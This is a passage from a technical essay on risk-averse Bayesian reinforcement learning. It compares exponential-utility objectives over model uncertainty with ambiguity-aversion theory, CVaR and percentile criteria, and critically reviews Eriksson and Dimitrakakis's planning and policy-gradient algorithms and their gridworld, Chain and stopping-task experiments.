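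Repetition provides a better argument for the epistemic objective. Suppose an operator commits to one policy for 100 episodes in the same environment and cares about the average return per episode. With β = −0.2 applied to that average, LOTTERY is worth about 5.96, because good and bad draws largely cancel. UNKNOWN is still worth 3.03, because the same model holds in all 100 episodes. As the number of episodes grows, the total-return objective applied to the average approaches the epistemic objective. This gives a company running a thousand taxis on one policy a reason to use the epistemic objective, but the reason doesn't apply to a passenger with one train to catch.

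### Caution as a tilted belief

An agent with the epistemic objective values a policy as though its belief were more pessimistic than it is. That belief is found by multiplying each b(m) by exp(βJ<sub>m</sub>) and rescaling so that the results sum to 1. This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, with exp(βJ<sub>m</sub>) in place of the probability of an observation. For UNKNOWN at β = −0.2, the weight is 0.5 × 0.091 ≈ 0.045 for the good model and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the bad one. Rescaling gives a belief of 0.08 in the good model and 0.92 in the bad one, compared with the original 0.5 in each.

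The expected return under this tilted belief is only about 1, while the certainty equivalent is 3.03. The rest is a penalty for how far the belief has moved. For negative β,

$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta = \min_q \Big\{ \sum_m q(m)\, J_m + \frac{1}{|\beta|}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b) \Big\}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b) = \sum_m q(m) \log \frac{q(m)}{b(m)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when q equals b and grows as they separate. One can picture an opponent who chooses the belief q that makes the policy look worst, but who has to pay for departing from the agent's own belief. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, give this form for the exponential case and credit it to economists. For UNKNOWN, the opponent's options include these:

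| Probability of the bad model under q | Expected return | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.96 | 3.36 |
| 0.92 | 1.00 | 2.03 | 3.03 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

The minimum is at 0.92 and equals the certainty equivalent, as it should.

The last row also shows that, under exponential utility, a β that looks sensible for returns of about 12 can be absurd for larger ones. At β = −0.2, the opponent can always make the bad model certain for a penalty of 3.47, so UNKNOWN can never be worth more than that. If the good model returned a million instead of 12, the agent would still take LOTTERY, and the total-return agent would still take SAFE.

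The tilt is different for each policy. LOTTERY has the same expected return under both models, so the belief remains evenly split between them when the agent evaluates that policy. However, Bäuerle and Rieder (2019) prove in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* that, under some continuity conditions, the policy that is best under the epistemic objective is also Bayes-optimal, in the ordinary risk-neutral sense, for a single tilted prior that is more pessimistic than the original.

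Bäuerle and Rieder give the example of a statistician who watches trials that succeed with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. She gives the 1/3 hypothesis a probability of 0.1. A wrong verdict costs her 10, and each further observation costs 1. At β = −0.1 (they minimise costs, so their parameter has the opposite sign), she acts as if the probability were 0.232. The shift is large, but it doesn't change her decision, because another observation is worthwhile only if the probability lies between 13/30 and 17/30. As she becomes more risk-averse, the tilted probability rises to 13/30 at a β of about −0.19. It stops there because taking one observation and basing her verdict on it has an expected cost of 4.33 under either hypothesis, so uncertainty about the model no longer affects her expected cost.

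Finding the right prior does not always determine the best policy. Suppose the agent's only options are UNKNOWN and its opposite, MIRROR, which pays 0 under the good model and 12 under the bad one. Each is worth 3.03 under the epistemic objective. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected return is 6 under both models, so the coin toss is worth 6. Bäuerle and Rieder state that some deterministic policy is always optimal, but here both deterministic policies are worth almost 3 less than the coin toss. The even belief is the most pessimistic prior in this problem, and UNKNOWN, MIRROR and the coin toss are all Bayes-optimal for it, although only the coin toss is optimal under the epistemic objective.

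The coin toss may not protect the agent. Once the coin has landed, the agent has either UNKNOWN or MIRROR. Under the total-return objective, the toss changes nothing, because the return is equally likely to be 0 or 12 with or without it.

### From the worst model to the best

The penalty in the KL form is divided by |β|, so a more risk-averse agent faces an opponent who is penalised less for moving the belief. As β goes to minus infinity, the penalty vanishes and the certainty equivalent falls to the expected return under the worst model that the belief does not rule out. With positive β, the minimum becomes a maximum and the penalty is subtracted, so the certainty equivalent rises to the expected return under the best such model as β goes to infinity. The table gives epistemic values for UNKNOWN, first with an even belief and then with a belief of 1% in the bad model.

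| β | Bad model has probability 0.5 | Bad model has probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| → −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| −1 | 0.69 | 4.60 |
| −0.2 | 3.03 | 11.52 |
| 0 | 6 | 11.88 |
| +0.2 | 8.97 | 11.95 |
| +1 | 11.31 | 11.99 |
| → +∞ | 12 | 12 |

At moderate β, the probabilities the agent assigns to the models strongly affect its choice. With a 1% belief in the bad model, it prefers UNKNOWN to LOTTERY until β falls to about −0.77. As β → ±∞, a one-in-a-million model counts as much as a likely one.

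*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément et al., 2026) presents these cases in one framework. When the dynamics are random, a policy's expected return is also random, and the planner applies a risk measure to it. Taking the lowest possible value gives a robust MDP, and taking the highest gives an optimistic MDP, in which the agent plans as though the most favourable dynamics were true.

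The worst-case limit works poorly with the Dirichlet beliefs that reinforcement-learning agents often use, because a Dirichlet belief with positive counts never rules out any set of transition probabilities. After forty trips without a blockage, or even forty thousand, the taxi's belief still allows for a side street that is almost always blocked, so an agent at the limit would learn nothing from those trips. Robust planners avoid this by considering only a set of plausible models, often estimated from data.

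At a fixed β, data has the opposite effect. If the agent sees three wins in four tosses of the BIASED coin, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the favourable coin from 0.5 to 0.9. The last row shows the result when the agent is certain.

| Belief in the favourable coin | Expected return | Total-return value, β = −0.2 | Epistemic value, β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.03 | 5.15 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 5.06 | 7.96 |
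| 1 | 9.0 | 5.73 | 9.00 |

The epistemic discount shrinks from 0.85 to 0.44 and then to zero, while the total-return discount stays near 3 because the coin flip is still random. Once the belief has settled on one model, maximising the epistemic objective means maximising the expected return under that model, so the agent follows the risk-neutral optimum. *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Bariletto and Ho, 2024) proves a similar result for training statistical models. As data accumulates, a criterion of the epistemic type comes to rank each choice by its true expected loss.

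Eriksson and Dimitrakakis add, however, that the agent may behave very differently from a risk-neutral one while it is still learning. They also note that if the agent faces a different environment in each episode without being told which, some model uncertainty returns each time.

### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Economists had the epistemic objective long before reinforcement learning researchers did, because of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, and most would also rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green".

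No single set of probabilities explains both choices. Preferring red to blue implies that red is more likely than blue. The other preference implies the reverse, because both of its bets pay the same on green. The pattern violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which if two bets pay the same in some event, that payment should not affect the choice between them.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the 60 balls are either all blue or all green, that we consider both cases equally likely, and that a winning bet pays 10.

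| Bet | Expected return if all blue | Expected return if all green | Total-return value, β = −0.2 | Epistemic value, β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.70 | 3.33 |
| Blue | 6.67 | 0 | 1.70 | 2.30 |
| Blue or green | 6.67 | 6.67 | 4.30 | 6.67 |
| Red or green | 3.33 | 10 | 4.30 | 5.63 |

The epistemic objective reproduces both choices. The total-return objective gives a tie each time, whatever the value of β.

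Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, built a general theory of such preferences. "Ambiguity" is their word for uncertainty about which probabilities are right. A person with these preferences maximises

$$\sum_m b(m)\, \varphi\big( \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid m] \big)$$

where u expresses the attitude to chance and φ the attitude to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions. People maximise expected utility when they know the odds. They also maximise expected utility, possibly with a different utility function, when they bet on which model is true. And they treat any option as a bet on models that pays, under each model, the option's certainty equivalent there.

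Both objectives are special cases. If φ is linear, the person adds no further caution for ambiguity, which gives the total-return objective. The epistemic objective has a linear u and an exponential φ, a case that Klibanoff and colleagues call constant ambiguity aversion. If the person becomes infinitely averse to ambiguity, they consider only the worst model.

The theory also covers everything in between. With exponential functions, an agent can have one risk parameter for chance and another for models:

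$$\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{model}}} \log \sum_m b(m) \exp\big( \beta_{\text{model}}\, \mathrm{CE}_{\beta_{\text{chance}}}[X \mid m] \big)$$

Setting β<sub>chance</sub> = β<sub>model</sub> gives the total-return objective, and setting β<sub>chance</sub> = 0 gives the epistemic objective. The agent is ambiguity-averse in the economists' sense if β<sub>model</sub> is more negative than β<sub>chance</sub>. With β<sub>chance</sub> = −0.05 and β<sub>model</sub> = −0.2, LOTTERY is worth 5.11, BIASED 4.51 and UNKNOWN 3.03, so the agent chooses LOTTERY but no longer prefers BIASED to SAFE.

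Applying the utility function to uncertainty about the dynamics requires someone to decide which uncertainty belongs inside a model and which lies between models. Suppose a programmer describes UNKNOWN as a single model with a hidden fair coin toss before the episode. The predictions for one episode don't change, but the epistemic value rises from 3.03 to 6 because the uncertainty now counts as chance. The total-return value stays at 3.03.

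Economists have argued over a similar difficulty. *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) describes a thought experiment in which a draw from a hidden urn determines the contents of the urn that people bet on. Someone who dislikes vague odds should dislike them in the hidden urn too, yet the smooth ambiguity model, as Epstein applies it, allows no such aversion to bets on the hidden draw. Epstein then supposes that people learn a little more about the hidden urn. Explaining how their choices would change requires a different φ, although only their information has changed. Epstein concludes that φ is not a stable trait and that a φ measured in one setting cannot be used in another.

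Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein left the hidden urn out of the description of the problem. If each possible composition of the hidden urn counts as a model, the aversion appears in bets on both urns, and the new information changes only the belief. The reply answers the example, but it also confirms that much depends on getting the list of models right, and a value of β measured with one list may not carry over to another.

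Repetition can separate chance from uncertainty about the model. A hidden coin that the environment tosses again before every episode is chance, while a fact that stays the same across episodes is part of the model, and data can reveal it. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the theory a foundation that includes this case, in which the decision-maker believes observation can recover the true probabilities.

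### Is extra caution about ignorance rational?

An agent need not make Ellsberg's choices just because people do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that the choices are mistakes, because making them consistently leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

In the urn example, the epistemic agent values "blue or green" at 6.67 and "red or green" at 5.63 before the draw. Suppose it then learns that the ball is not green and may choose again between red and blue. By Bayes' rule, "all blue" now has a probability of 0.75, since a ball that isn't green is three times as likely under that model. Red is then worth 4.35 and blue 4.02, so the agent wants to switch to red. If it foresees this and cannot commit to its first choice, it knows it will end up with "red or green", and it would give up as much as 1.04 to avoid learning that the ball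 is not green.

If the agent instead sticks to its original plan, its choice between red and blue depends on whether it also held a prize for green, even though it already knows that the ball is not green. If holding that prize had cost money, the agent would be letting a sunk cost affect its choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that these problems affect every model of this kind, including the smooth model. They explain Ellsberg's choices as misapplied caution, which is sound in ordinary life because the person offering a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them.

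On the other side, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without information any choice of prior is arbitrary, and that admitting this is more rational than pretending to have a prior. This supports planning with a whole set of priors better than it supports the epistemic objective, which has to start from an exact belief and then tilt it. Nehring, answering Al-Najjar and Weinstein, takes a middle position. He thinks rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness, but regards ambiguity aversion as only a "semi-rational" response. Klibanoff and colleagues themselves call the normative case for breaking the sure-thing principle "debatable".

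The sunk-cost and information examples are strong evidence against the epistemic objective for an agent that keeps learning and revising its plan, and the same reversals complicate step-by-step planning. These problems matter less to an operator who fixes one policy and runs it many times, because ordinary risk aversion about the average return can lead that operator to the epistemic objective without any special aversion to not knowing the dynamics.

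### CVaR and percentiles over models

A planner can apply other risk measures to the same random number, J<sub>m</sub>(π). Percentile optimisation, which Benyamine and colleagues trace to work by Delage and Mannor in 2010, maximises a level of expected return that the policy reaches with high probability under the belief:

$$\max_{\pi,\, z} \; z \quad \text{such that} \quad \Pr_b\big( J_m(\pi) \ge z \big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

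At α = 0.05, the agent is 95% confident that its expected return is at least z. CVaR at level α over models is the average of J<sub>m</sub>(π) over the worst fraction α of the belief. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe this fraction as the "least likely" models, but their formula selects the models with the lowest expected return, which may well be the most likely ones.

Both cases first average over the randomness within each model, so LOTTERY is worth 6 at every α. The differences appear with UNKNOWN, so the table varies the probability and payoff of its bad model and keeps the good model's payoff at 12.

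| Bad model | Mean | Percentile, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Epistemic value, β = −0.2 | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5, pays 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Probability 0.04, pays 0 | 11.52 | 12 | 2.4 | 10.31 | 0 |
| Probability 0.04, pays −100 | 7.52 | 12 | −77.6 | −83.9 | −100 |

A disaster less likely than α doesn't affect the percentile criterion, however large it is, so the criterion gives the same value for the last two rows. CVaR depends on the size of the loss. With an even belief, the percentile value of UNKNOWN jumps from 0 to 12 as α passes one half, while its CVaR rises gradually and exceeds the value of SAFE once α passes 0.86.

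CVaR also has a form in which an opponent chooses the belief. Bäuerle and Rieder show that it is the lowest expected return over all beliefs q that satisfy

$$q(m) \le \frac{b(m)}{\alpha} \quad \text{for every } m$$

(They write 1 − γ for α.) The opponent incurs no penalty for changing the models' probabilities, but at α = 0.05 it can make any model at most 20 times as likely. Under exponential utility, the change in probability has no such limit and depends on how much is at stake. In the table, a loss of 100 is enough to raise a probability from 0.04 to nearly 1.

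This makes α easier to set than β. Converting rewards from dollars to cents doesn't change the choice under CVaR or the percentile criterion, and people can interpret "the worst 5% of models" without knowing the scale of the returns. However, neither criterion offers an easy way to compute the best policy. Benyamine and colleagues list percentile optimisation as NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. They list the difficulty of optimising CVaR and exponential utility over models as unknown.

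## Two algorithms and their tests in gridworld, chain and stopping tasks

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis had no efficient exact method for the epistemic objective, so they approximated it in two ways and tested whether aversion to model uncertainty changes what a learning agent does. Their 2019 preprint and short 2020 conference paper are an early direct test of this question. One algorithm plans backwards through several models at once and suits problems with few states. The other adjusts a neural-network policy by trial and error in simulated models and can handle continuous states.

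### Backward induction over several models

The planner begins with a list of possible models and the agent's belief b(m) in each. For every model m it keeps a table V<sub>m</sub>(s), which holds the expected return from state s if m is true. It then repeats three calculations until the tables stop changing:

$$Q_m(s,a) = R_m(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_m(s' \mid s,a)\, V_m(s')$$

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_m b(m)\, U\big(Q_m(s,a)\big)$$

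$$V_m(s) = Q_m\big(s, \pi(s)\big)$$

The top line is the ordinary Bellman calculation, done separately in each model. The planner averages over next states before applying the utility function, so it doesn't penalize randomness in a model's transitions.

The middle line compares actions across models and is the only place where β has an effect. It picks one action per state for all the models, since the agent does not know which model it is in.

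The last line gives the value of that shared action in each model, even where a different action would be better. If each table instead stored the value of its own best action, the planner would be evaluating a policy that requires knowing the true model in advance.

Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, had introduced the same loop with U(x) = x and called it multi-MDP backwards induction, or MMBI. Both versions are approximate because they hold the belief fixed during planning. Neither of the later papers proves that the risk-averse loop converges. Dimitrakakis avoids the question by planning for a fixed number of steps.

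A small case uses the room from the earlier example, with SAFE and BIASED inside. BIASED is worth 9 under the favourable model and 3 under the unfavourable one, and the agent assigns the two models equal probability. As before, trying to enter gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, β is −0.2 and there is no discounting, but staying outside now gives a reward of 3.5.

| State and action | Q, favourable model | Q, unfavourable model | Mean | Certainty equivalent |
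|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room: SAFE | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Room: BIASED | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5.15 |
| Outside: stay | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Outside: try to enter | 6.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3.24 |

Ranking actions by average utility gives the same order as ranking them by certainty equivalent, so the planner chooses BIASED in the room. It writes 9 into the favourable model's table and 3 into the other. The next sweep uses these values to evaluate an attempt to enter the room from outside, which is worth −1 + 0.8 × 9 = 6.2 in the favourable model and −1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4 in the other. A risk-neutral agent would try to enter, but this one stays outside and loses 0.3 in expected return.

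The one-in-five risk of failing to get in is not the reason for that decision. The agent would take the same risk if the room held LOTTERY, which is worth 6 under both models, because an attempt would then be worth 3.8 under both.

### How many models to sample

A Dirichlet belief covers infinitely many models, so the planner has to sample from it and use the sample as its list of models. Computation grows in proportion to the number of models drawn. With a single model, the method becomes posterior sampling (PSRL), a popular algorithm that draws one model from the belief, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The risk parameter then has no effect, because every increasing utility function ranks actions in the same order when there is only one model.

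Dimitrakakis used Chain, a standard test of exploration, to measure the effect of sample size. *Inferential Induction* (Jorge, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) describes Chain as five states in a row with two actions. Moving forward gives no reward until the last state, where it gives a reward of 10 every time. Going back to the start gives a reward of 2. One time in five, the chosen action has the opposite effect. In the long run, an agent that always tries to move forward averages a reward of about 3.68 per step, and one that always tries to go back averages 1.60.

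Over 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps, the risk-neutral version of the algorithm collected an average of 3,166 in reward with one sampled model, 3,358 with eight and 3,376 with sixteen. An agent that planned with the mean MDP collected 3,287. With one sample the agent explored too much, while the mean-MDP agent often got stuck on an inferior policy.

Eight models are therefore nearly enough for a risk-neutral agent in this task, although the paper's theoretical guarantee would require about 216 million to bring the expected loss below 1. A risk-averse agent needs more, because its decision may depend on a model that rarely appears in a sample. Suppose the bad model of UNKNOWN has a probability of 1%. At β = −1, UNKNOWN is then worth 4.60, so the agent should prefer LOTTERY. But a sample of sixteen models contains no bad model 85% of the time, and in those cases the planner values UNKNOWN at 12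 and chooses it.

### A policy gradient with tilted weights

For larger problems, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis represent the policy with a neural network that has one hidden layer and weights θ. The network scores each action, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities. Policy-gradient methods improve such a policy by moving θ in the direction that raises the objective fastest.

Write J<sub>m</sub> for the policy's expected return under model m. The epistemic certainty equivalent is (1/β) log Z, where Z is the sum of b(m) exp(βJ<sub>m</sub>) over the models. Differentiating the logarithm gives (1/β) times the gradient of Z divided by Z. Differentiating the exponentials brings down a factor β, which cancels the one in front:

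$$\nabla_\theta \Big( \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log Z \Big) = \sum_m q(m)\, \nabla_\theta J_m, \qquad q(m) = \frac{b(m)\, e^{\beta J_m}}{\sum_k b(k)\, e^{\beta J_k}}$$

The weights q(m) are the tilted belief from the previous section, and they change as the policy changes. A risk-averse agent therefore follows the ordinary policy gradient, but with more weight on the models in which its current policy does badly.

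Suppose the policy takes UNKNOWN with probability p and SAFE otherwise, and the agent believes the good and bad models are equally likely. The expected return is 5 + 7p under the good model and 5 − 5p under the bad one, so its gradients with respect to p are +7 and −5. A risk-neutral agent weights these equally, which gives an overall gradient of +1, so it raises p until it always takes UNKNOWN. At p = 0.5, a risk-averse agent with β = −0.2 gives the bad model a weight of 0.77, so its overall gradient is −2.2 and it lowers p.

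It doesn't lower p to zero, because near p = 0 the policy earns almost the same under both models, so the weights are nearly equal and the gradient is again close to +1. The gradient is zero at p = 0.14, where the certainty equivalent is 5.07, slightly better than the 5 from SAFE. Backward induction can do no better than SAFE here because it chooses a single action in each state. As with the coin toss between UNKNOWN and MIRROR, the gain comes from averaging over episodes and does not protect the agent within any single episode.

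To estimate the ordinary gradient within a model, the algorithm uses REINFORCE, a classic method that simulates episodes, known as rollouts, and makes the actions in each more likely in proportion to the return that followed:

$$\nabla_\theta J_m = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\Big|\, m \Big]$$

The agent draws models from its belief, improves the policy in simulation, follows the new policy for one real episode, and updates the belief with what it saw. The pseudocode in both papers subtracts the estimated gradient, which would make the policy worse. This is presumably a misprint or a leftover from a version that minimised costs.

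### Two sources of error in the gradient

The formula for the gradient is a fraction, and the algorithm estimates the top and the bottom by sampling. The preprint says to use independent samples for the two "to avoid bias", and Eriksson repeats the advice in his thesis. Independence removes only part of the bias. If N is the estimate of the top and D the estimate of the bottom,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{N}{D}\Big] = \mathbb{E}[N]\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{D}\Big] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{\mathbb{E}[D]}$$

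because the average of 1/D is larger than 1 divided by the average of D.

For a policy that always takes UNKNOWN at β = −0.2, exp(βJ<sub>m</sub>) is 0.091 in the good model and 1 in the bad one. If the algorithm samples one model for the denominator, the estimated gradient is on average 3.3 times as long as it should be. With ten models, it is 9% too long. This error scales every component of the gradient equally, so the direction is still right on average. The practical problem is variance, because with one sampled model some steps are eleven times as long as others solely due to which model was drawn.

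The direction does go wrong when the algorithm has to estimate the J<sub>m</sub> inside the exponential. As printed, the pseudocode puts the return of a single rollout there. Averaged over many rollouts in the same model, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ e^{\beta R} \mid m \big] = e^{\beta\, \mathrm{CE}_\beta[R \mid m]}$$

so the weight of a model depends on its certainty equivalent, which includes a penalty for chance, instead of its expected return. The epistemic objective was supposed to leave chance out.

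Suppose a policy always earns 6 under one model and earns 0 or 12 with equal probability under another. Both models have the same expected return, so at β = −0.2 an even belief should stay even. With single rollouts, the weight of the random model is 81% too high, and its share rises from 0.50 to 0.64. The agent then puts too much weight on improving its policy in the random model. Chance affects the result only by changing the models' relative weights, so if only one model is possible, the error cancels and the agent is risk-neutral, as it should be.

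Averaging several rollouts before taking the exponential reduces the problem. With ten rollouts, the weight is 7% too high and the share is 0.52. The pseudocode includes an inner loop over rollouts, and the preprint says that each expected return has its own set, but neither paper says how many rollouts there were or whether they were averaged before taking the exponential.

Sampling more models would not help. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a nonlinear function is applied to a noisy average, the error generally disappears only if the number of samples in that inner average grows too. For smooth functions, it is most efficient to increase the number of outer samples as the square of the number of inner samples, so an agent that doubles its rollouts per model should quadruple the number of models. For a short list of models, the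 paper describes a better method: estimate each model's expected return separately from all of its rollouts, then combine the results.

A similar difficulty arises when a risk-averse agent has no transition model and learns only from sampled transitions. Jonnalagadda and colleagues note that sample averages inside the logarithm of the entropic Bellman equation are biased and numerically unstable, so they replace the expression with a lower bound that is easier to estimate.

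### Gridworld

The 2019 preprint tests backward induction on a small grid with water on some squares. The episode ends with a reward of 0 if the agent reaches the goal and −10 if it enters the water. Every other move gives a reward of −0.1. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, with γ = 0.99. The agent starts with Dirichlet counts of 0.5 for the transitions and must also learn the rewards.

Falling in at once is worse than never finding the goal, since wandering for all 100 steps brings a discounted penalty of only about 6.3. A sufficiently risk-averse agent could therefore give up on the goal, as the agent in the cliff problem did.

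Eriksson and Dimitrakakis measured regret against the best deterministic risk-neutral policy and averaged it over about 100 runs for several values of β. Risk-seeking agents had more regret, which they attribute to over-exploration. Risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in the number of falls.

This is reasonable evidence that seeking out model uncertainty increased regret in this grid, but much weaker evidence about the effects of caution. The low regret of the risk-averse agents could mean that caution adds little regret, but effective caution should also have prevented falls, and theirs prevented few. Perhaps the values of β were too close to zero to matter, or the agents learned the grid so fast that little model uncertainty soon remained.

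The preprint is also unclear about how much uncertainty there was. The main text says that all of it comes from not knowing the true model and shrinks with experience, but the appendix describes a second, almost identical grid with the goal in another place, added so that some uncertainty would always remain.

### Option pricing

The preprint tests the policy gradient on a stopping problem. An investor holds an offer that starts at 1. At each step the investor can accept it, which ends the episode, or wait at a cost of 0.1. After a wait, the offer doubles with probability p and otherwise halves, and it also shrinks by 5%. After 20 steps the investor must accept the current offer. The agent is not given p, which can be 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. It learns the transitions and rewards with Gaussian processes, a flexible way to represent beliefs about continuous functions.

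Outcomes in this problem depend heavily on chance. Even at p = 0.45, when the offer falls more often than it rises, its average grows by about 12% a step. Waiting therefore increases the average offer, but most investors who wait end up with less. An algorithm whose weights are affected by chance could easily go wrong here.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis found that the agent with β = −0.001 was "overly cautious", as was one that maximised CVaR over models, while the agents with −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like the risk-neutral ones. In theory the order should be the reverse, with β = −0.001 making the least difference and −0.1 the most.

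Risk preference cannot explain this order. The preprint lists a parameter K = 5 without explanation. If it is a cap on the payoff, returns lie between about −2 and 5. At β = −0.001, the tilt then changes the relative weight of any two models by less than 1%, so the agent is effectively risk-neutral. If there is no cap, returns can be much larger and every β has a stronger effect, but −0.1 should still produce the most cautious agent. The most likely explanation is training noise from REINFORCE's high-variance gradient estimates. The preprint acknowledges this variance and calls reducing it "of utmost importance".

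The risk-neutral reference agent, an ordinary policy-gradient learner, also trained on more data than the other agents, millions of episodes rather than hundreds of thousands. An agent that looks cautious next to the reference may just have had less time to learn the benefit of waiting. The difference in data does not explain why −0.001 and −0.01 gave different results, since both were in the group with less data. The experiment shows that the algorithm runs on a continuous problem, but it provides no evidence that β controls the agent's caution.

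### Fixed tasks and hidden tasks

The 2020 paper has a better design. It uses two versions each of Chain and a stopping problem. In the fixed version, the agent faces the same task in every episode. In the other, a new task is drawn at random before each episode, and the agent isn't told which.

Suppose an agent choosing between SAFE and UNKNOWN learns after every episode whether the good or the bad model was true. If the model never changes, a risk-averse and a risk-neutral agent can disagree only in the first episode, because both know the model from then on. If a coin toss picks the model before each episode, both agents start every episode with a belief of one half in each model. With β = −0.2, the risk-averse agent then keeps choosing SAFE, which lowers its expected return by 1 per episode but guarantees at least 5.

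Eriksson and Dimitrakakis compared their agents with three that ignore risk: PSRL, MMBI and Bayesian policy gradient (BPG), which is the risk-neutral form of their second algorithm. They also included ARSBI, a chance-averse agent that uses the temporal-difference approach to risk from the early 2000s. PSRL and MMBI are natural comparisons in Chain, and BPG is a natural comparison in the stopping problem. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis stated their predictions in advance.

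| Test | Prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, fixed task | Model-averse agent matches the risk-neutral ones; chance-averse agent does worse | All methods find the same best behaviour |
| Chain, hidden task | Model-averse agent does best on model risk | Only the model-averse agent finds a good cautious policy |
| Stopping, fixed task | As for the fixed Chain | Model-averse agent is similar to BPG; chance-averse agent behaves differently |
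| Stopping, hidden task | As for the hidden Chain | The text says only that more caution is to be expected |

The agreement in the fixed tasks supports the claim that aversion to model uncertainty fades as the agent learns. Jorge and colleagues found something similar for risk-neutral methods in Chain, where PSRL, MMBI and their own algorithm performed about equally over runs of a million steps. But the methods can still differ early on, and a test of final behaviour doesn't measure what the agent loses while learning. In Dimitrakakis's runs of 1,000 steps, the gap between using one sampled model and using sixteen was about 6%.

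One prediction failed, since the chance-averse agent did as well as the others in the fixed Chain. The paper attributes this to "minimal stochasticity" in the task. That is odd, because one action in five has the opposite effect, at least in the version that Jorge and colleagues describe. It seems more likely that moving forward is so much better on average that moderate caution about chance does not change the best policy.

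The hidden Chain provides the strongest result in either paper, because the agents' results diverged exactly where model uncertainty persisted. How strongly it supports the epistemic objective depends on what ARSBI, the chance-averse agent, was maximising. An agent with the total-return objective treats a hidden task like any other gamble, so it too would choose SAFE over UNKNOWN. If ARSBI had maximised that objective over the whole belief, it should also have found a cautious policy. The method it is based on handles chance within a single model, and the paper doesn't explain how ARSBI combines that method with a belief over several models. The result therefore shows that caution about chance alone can miss the risk from a hidden task, but not whether the epistemic objective does better than one that penalises both kinds of uncertainty.

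Repetition also fails to justify the epistemic objective when the task changes every episode, because good and bad tasks then average out over the runs, just as coin flips do. Caution in the hidden Chain makes sense for someone who cares about each episode separately, and that person should usually care about chance as well.

### What the plots can establish

The 2020 paper reports the expected return, the utility of the expected return, and the CVaR of the return for each agent. The model-averse agent was built to maximise the utility measure, so a higher score on it mainly confirms that the optimiser works. CVaR is more independent evidence, and the paper reports "excellent performance" on it with hidden tasks. When tasks vary between episodes, CVaR reflects the risk of a bad task as well as the risk from chance, although the paper describes it as a measure of risk from chance.

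Both papers present these results only as plots and contain no tables. The plots are clear enough to support the main claims about Chain, which are that one agent differs clearly from the rest or that several agents reach similar results. It is hard to tell from them how much expected return the cautious agent gave up, or whether a small difference is larger than the variation between runs. The text of the 2020 paper gives neither the number of runs nor the value of β.

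A table from *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014), an earlier study of a similar stopping problem, shows what is missing. The study trained a buyer to get a low price, so lower numbers are better and CVaR is the average of the highest costs. The actor-critic methods in the lower half of the table also learn a value function to steady the policy gradient. The last row gives one of two CVaR versions.

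| Learning method | Expected cost | Variance | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, risk-neutral | 0.88 | 0.26 | 2.09 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1.76 |
| Actor-critic, risk-neutral | 1.20 | 0.64 | 2.65 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR | 1.20 | 0.29 | 2.39 |

With policy gradients, the risk-averse buyer lowers CVaR by about 16% but pays 27% more on average. With actor-critic methods, CVaR falls by 10% and the average payment barely rises. The learning method affects the average payment more than the attitude to risk does, since the risk-neutral actor-critic buyer pays more than the risk-averse policy-gradient buyer. Comparisons of risk preferences are therefore convincing only if the agents use the same learning method and the same amount of data.

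Small effects also take many runs to detect. Dimitrakakis could distinguish 3,287 from 3,358 in Chain, a 2% difference, because 10,000 runs gave 95% confidence intervals of about ±12 and ±8. With 100 runs, the intervals would be ten times as wide and would overlap.

### Later tests of the same idea

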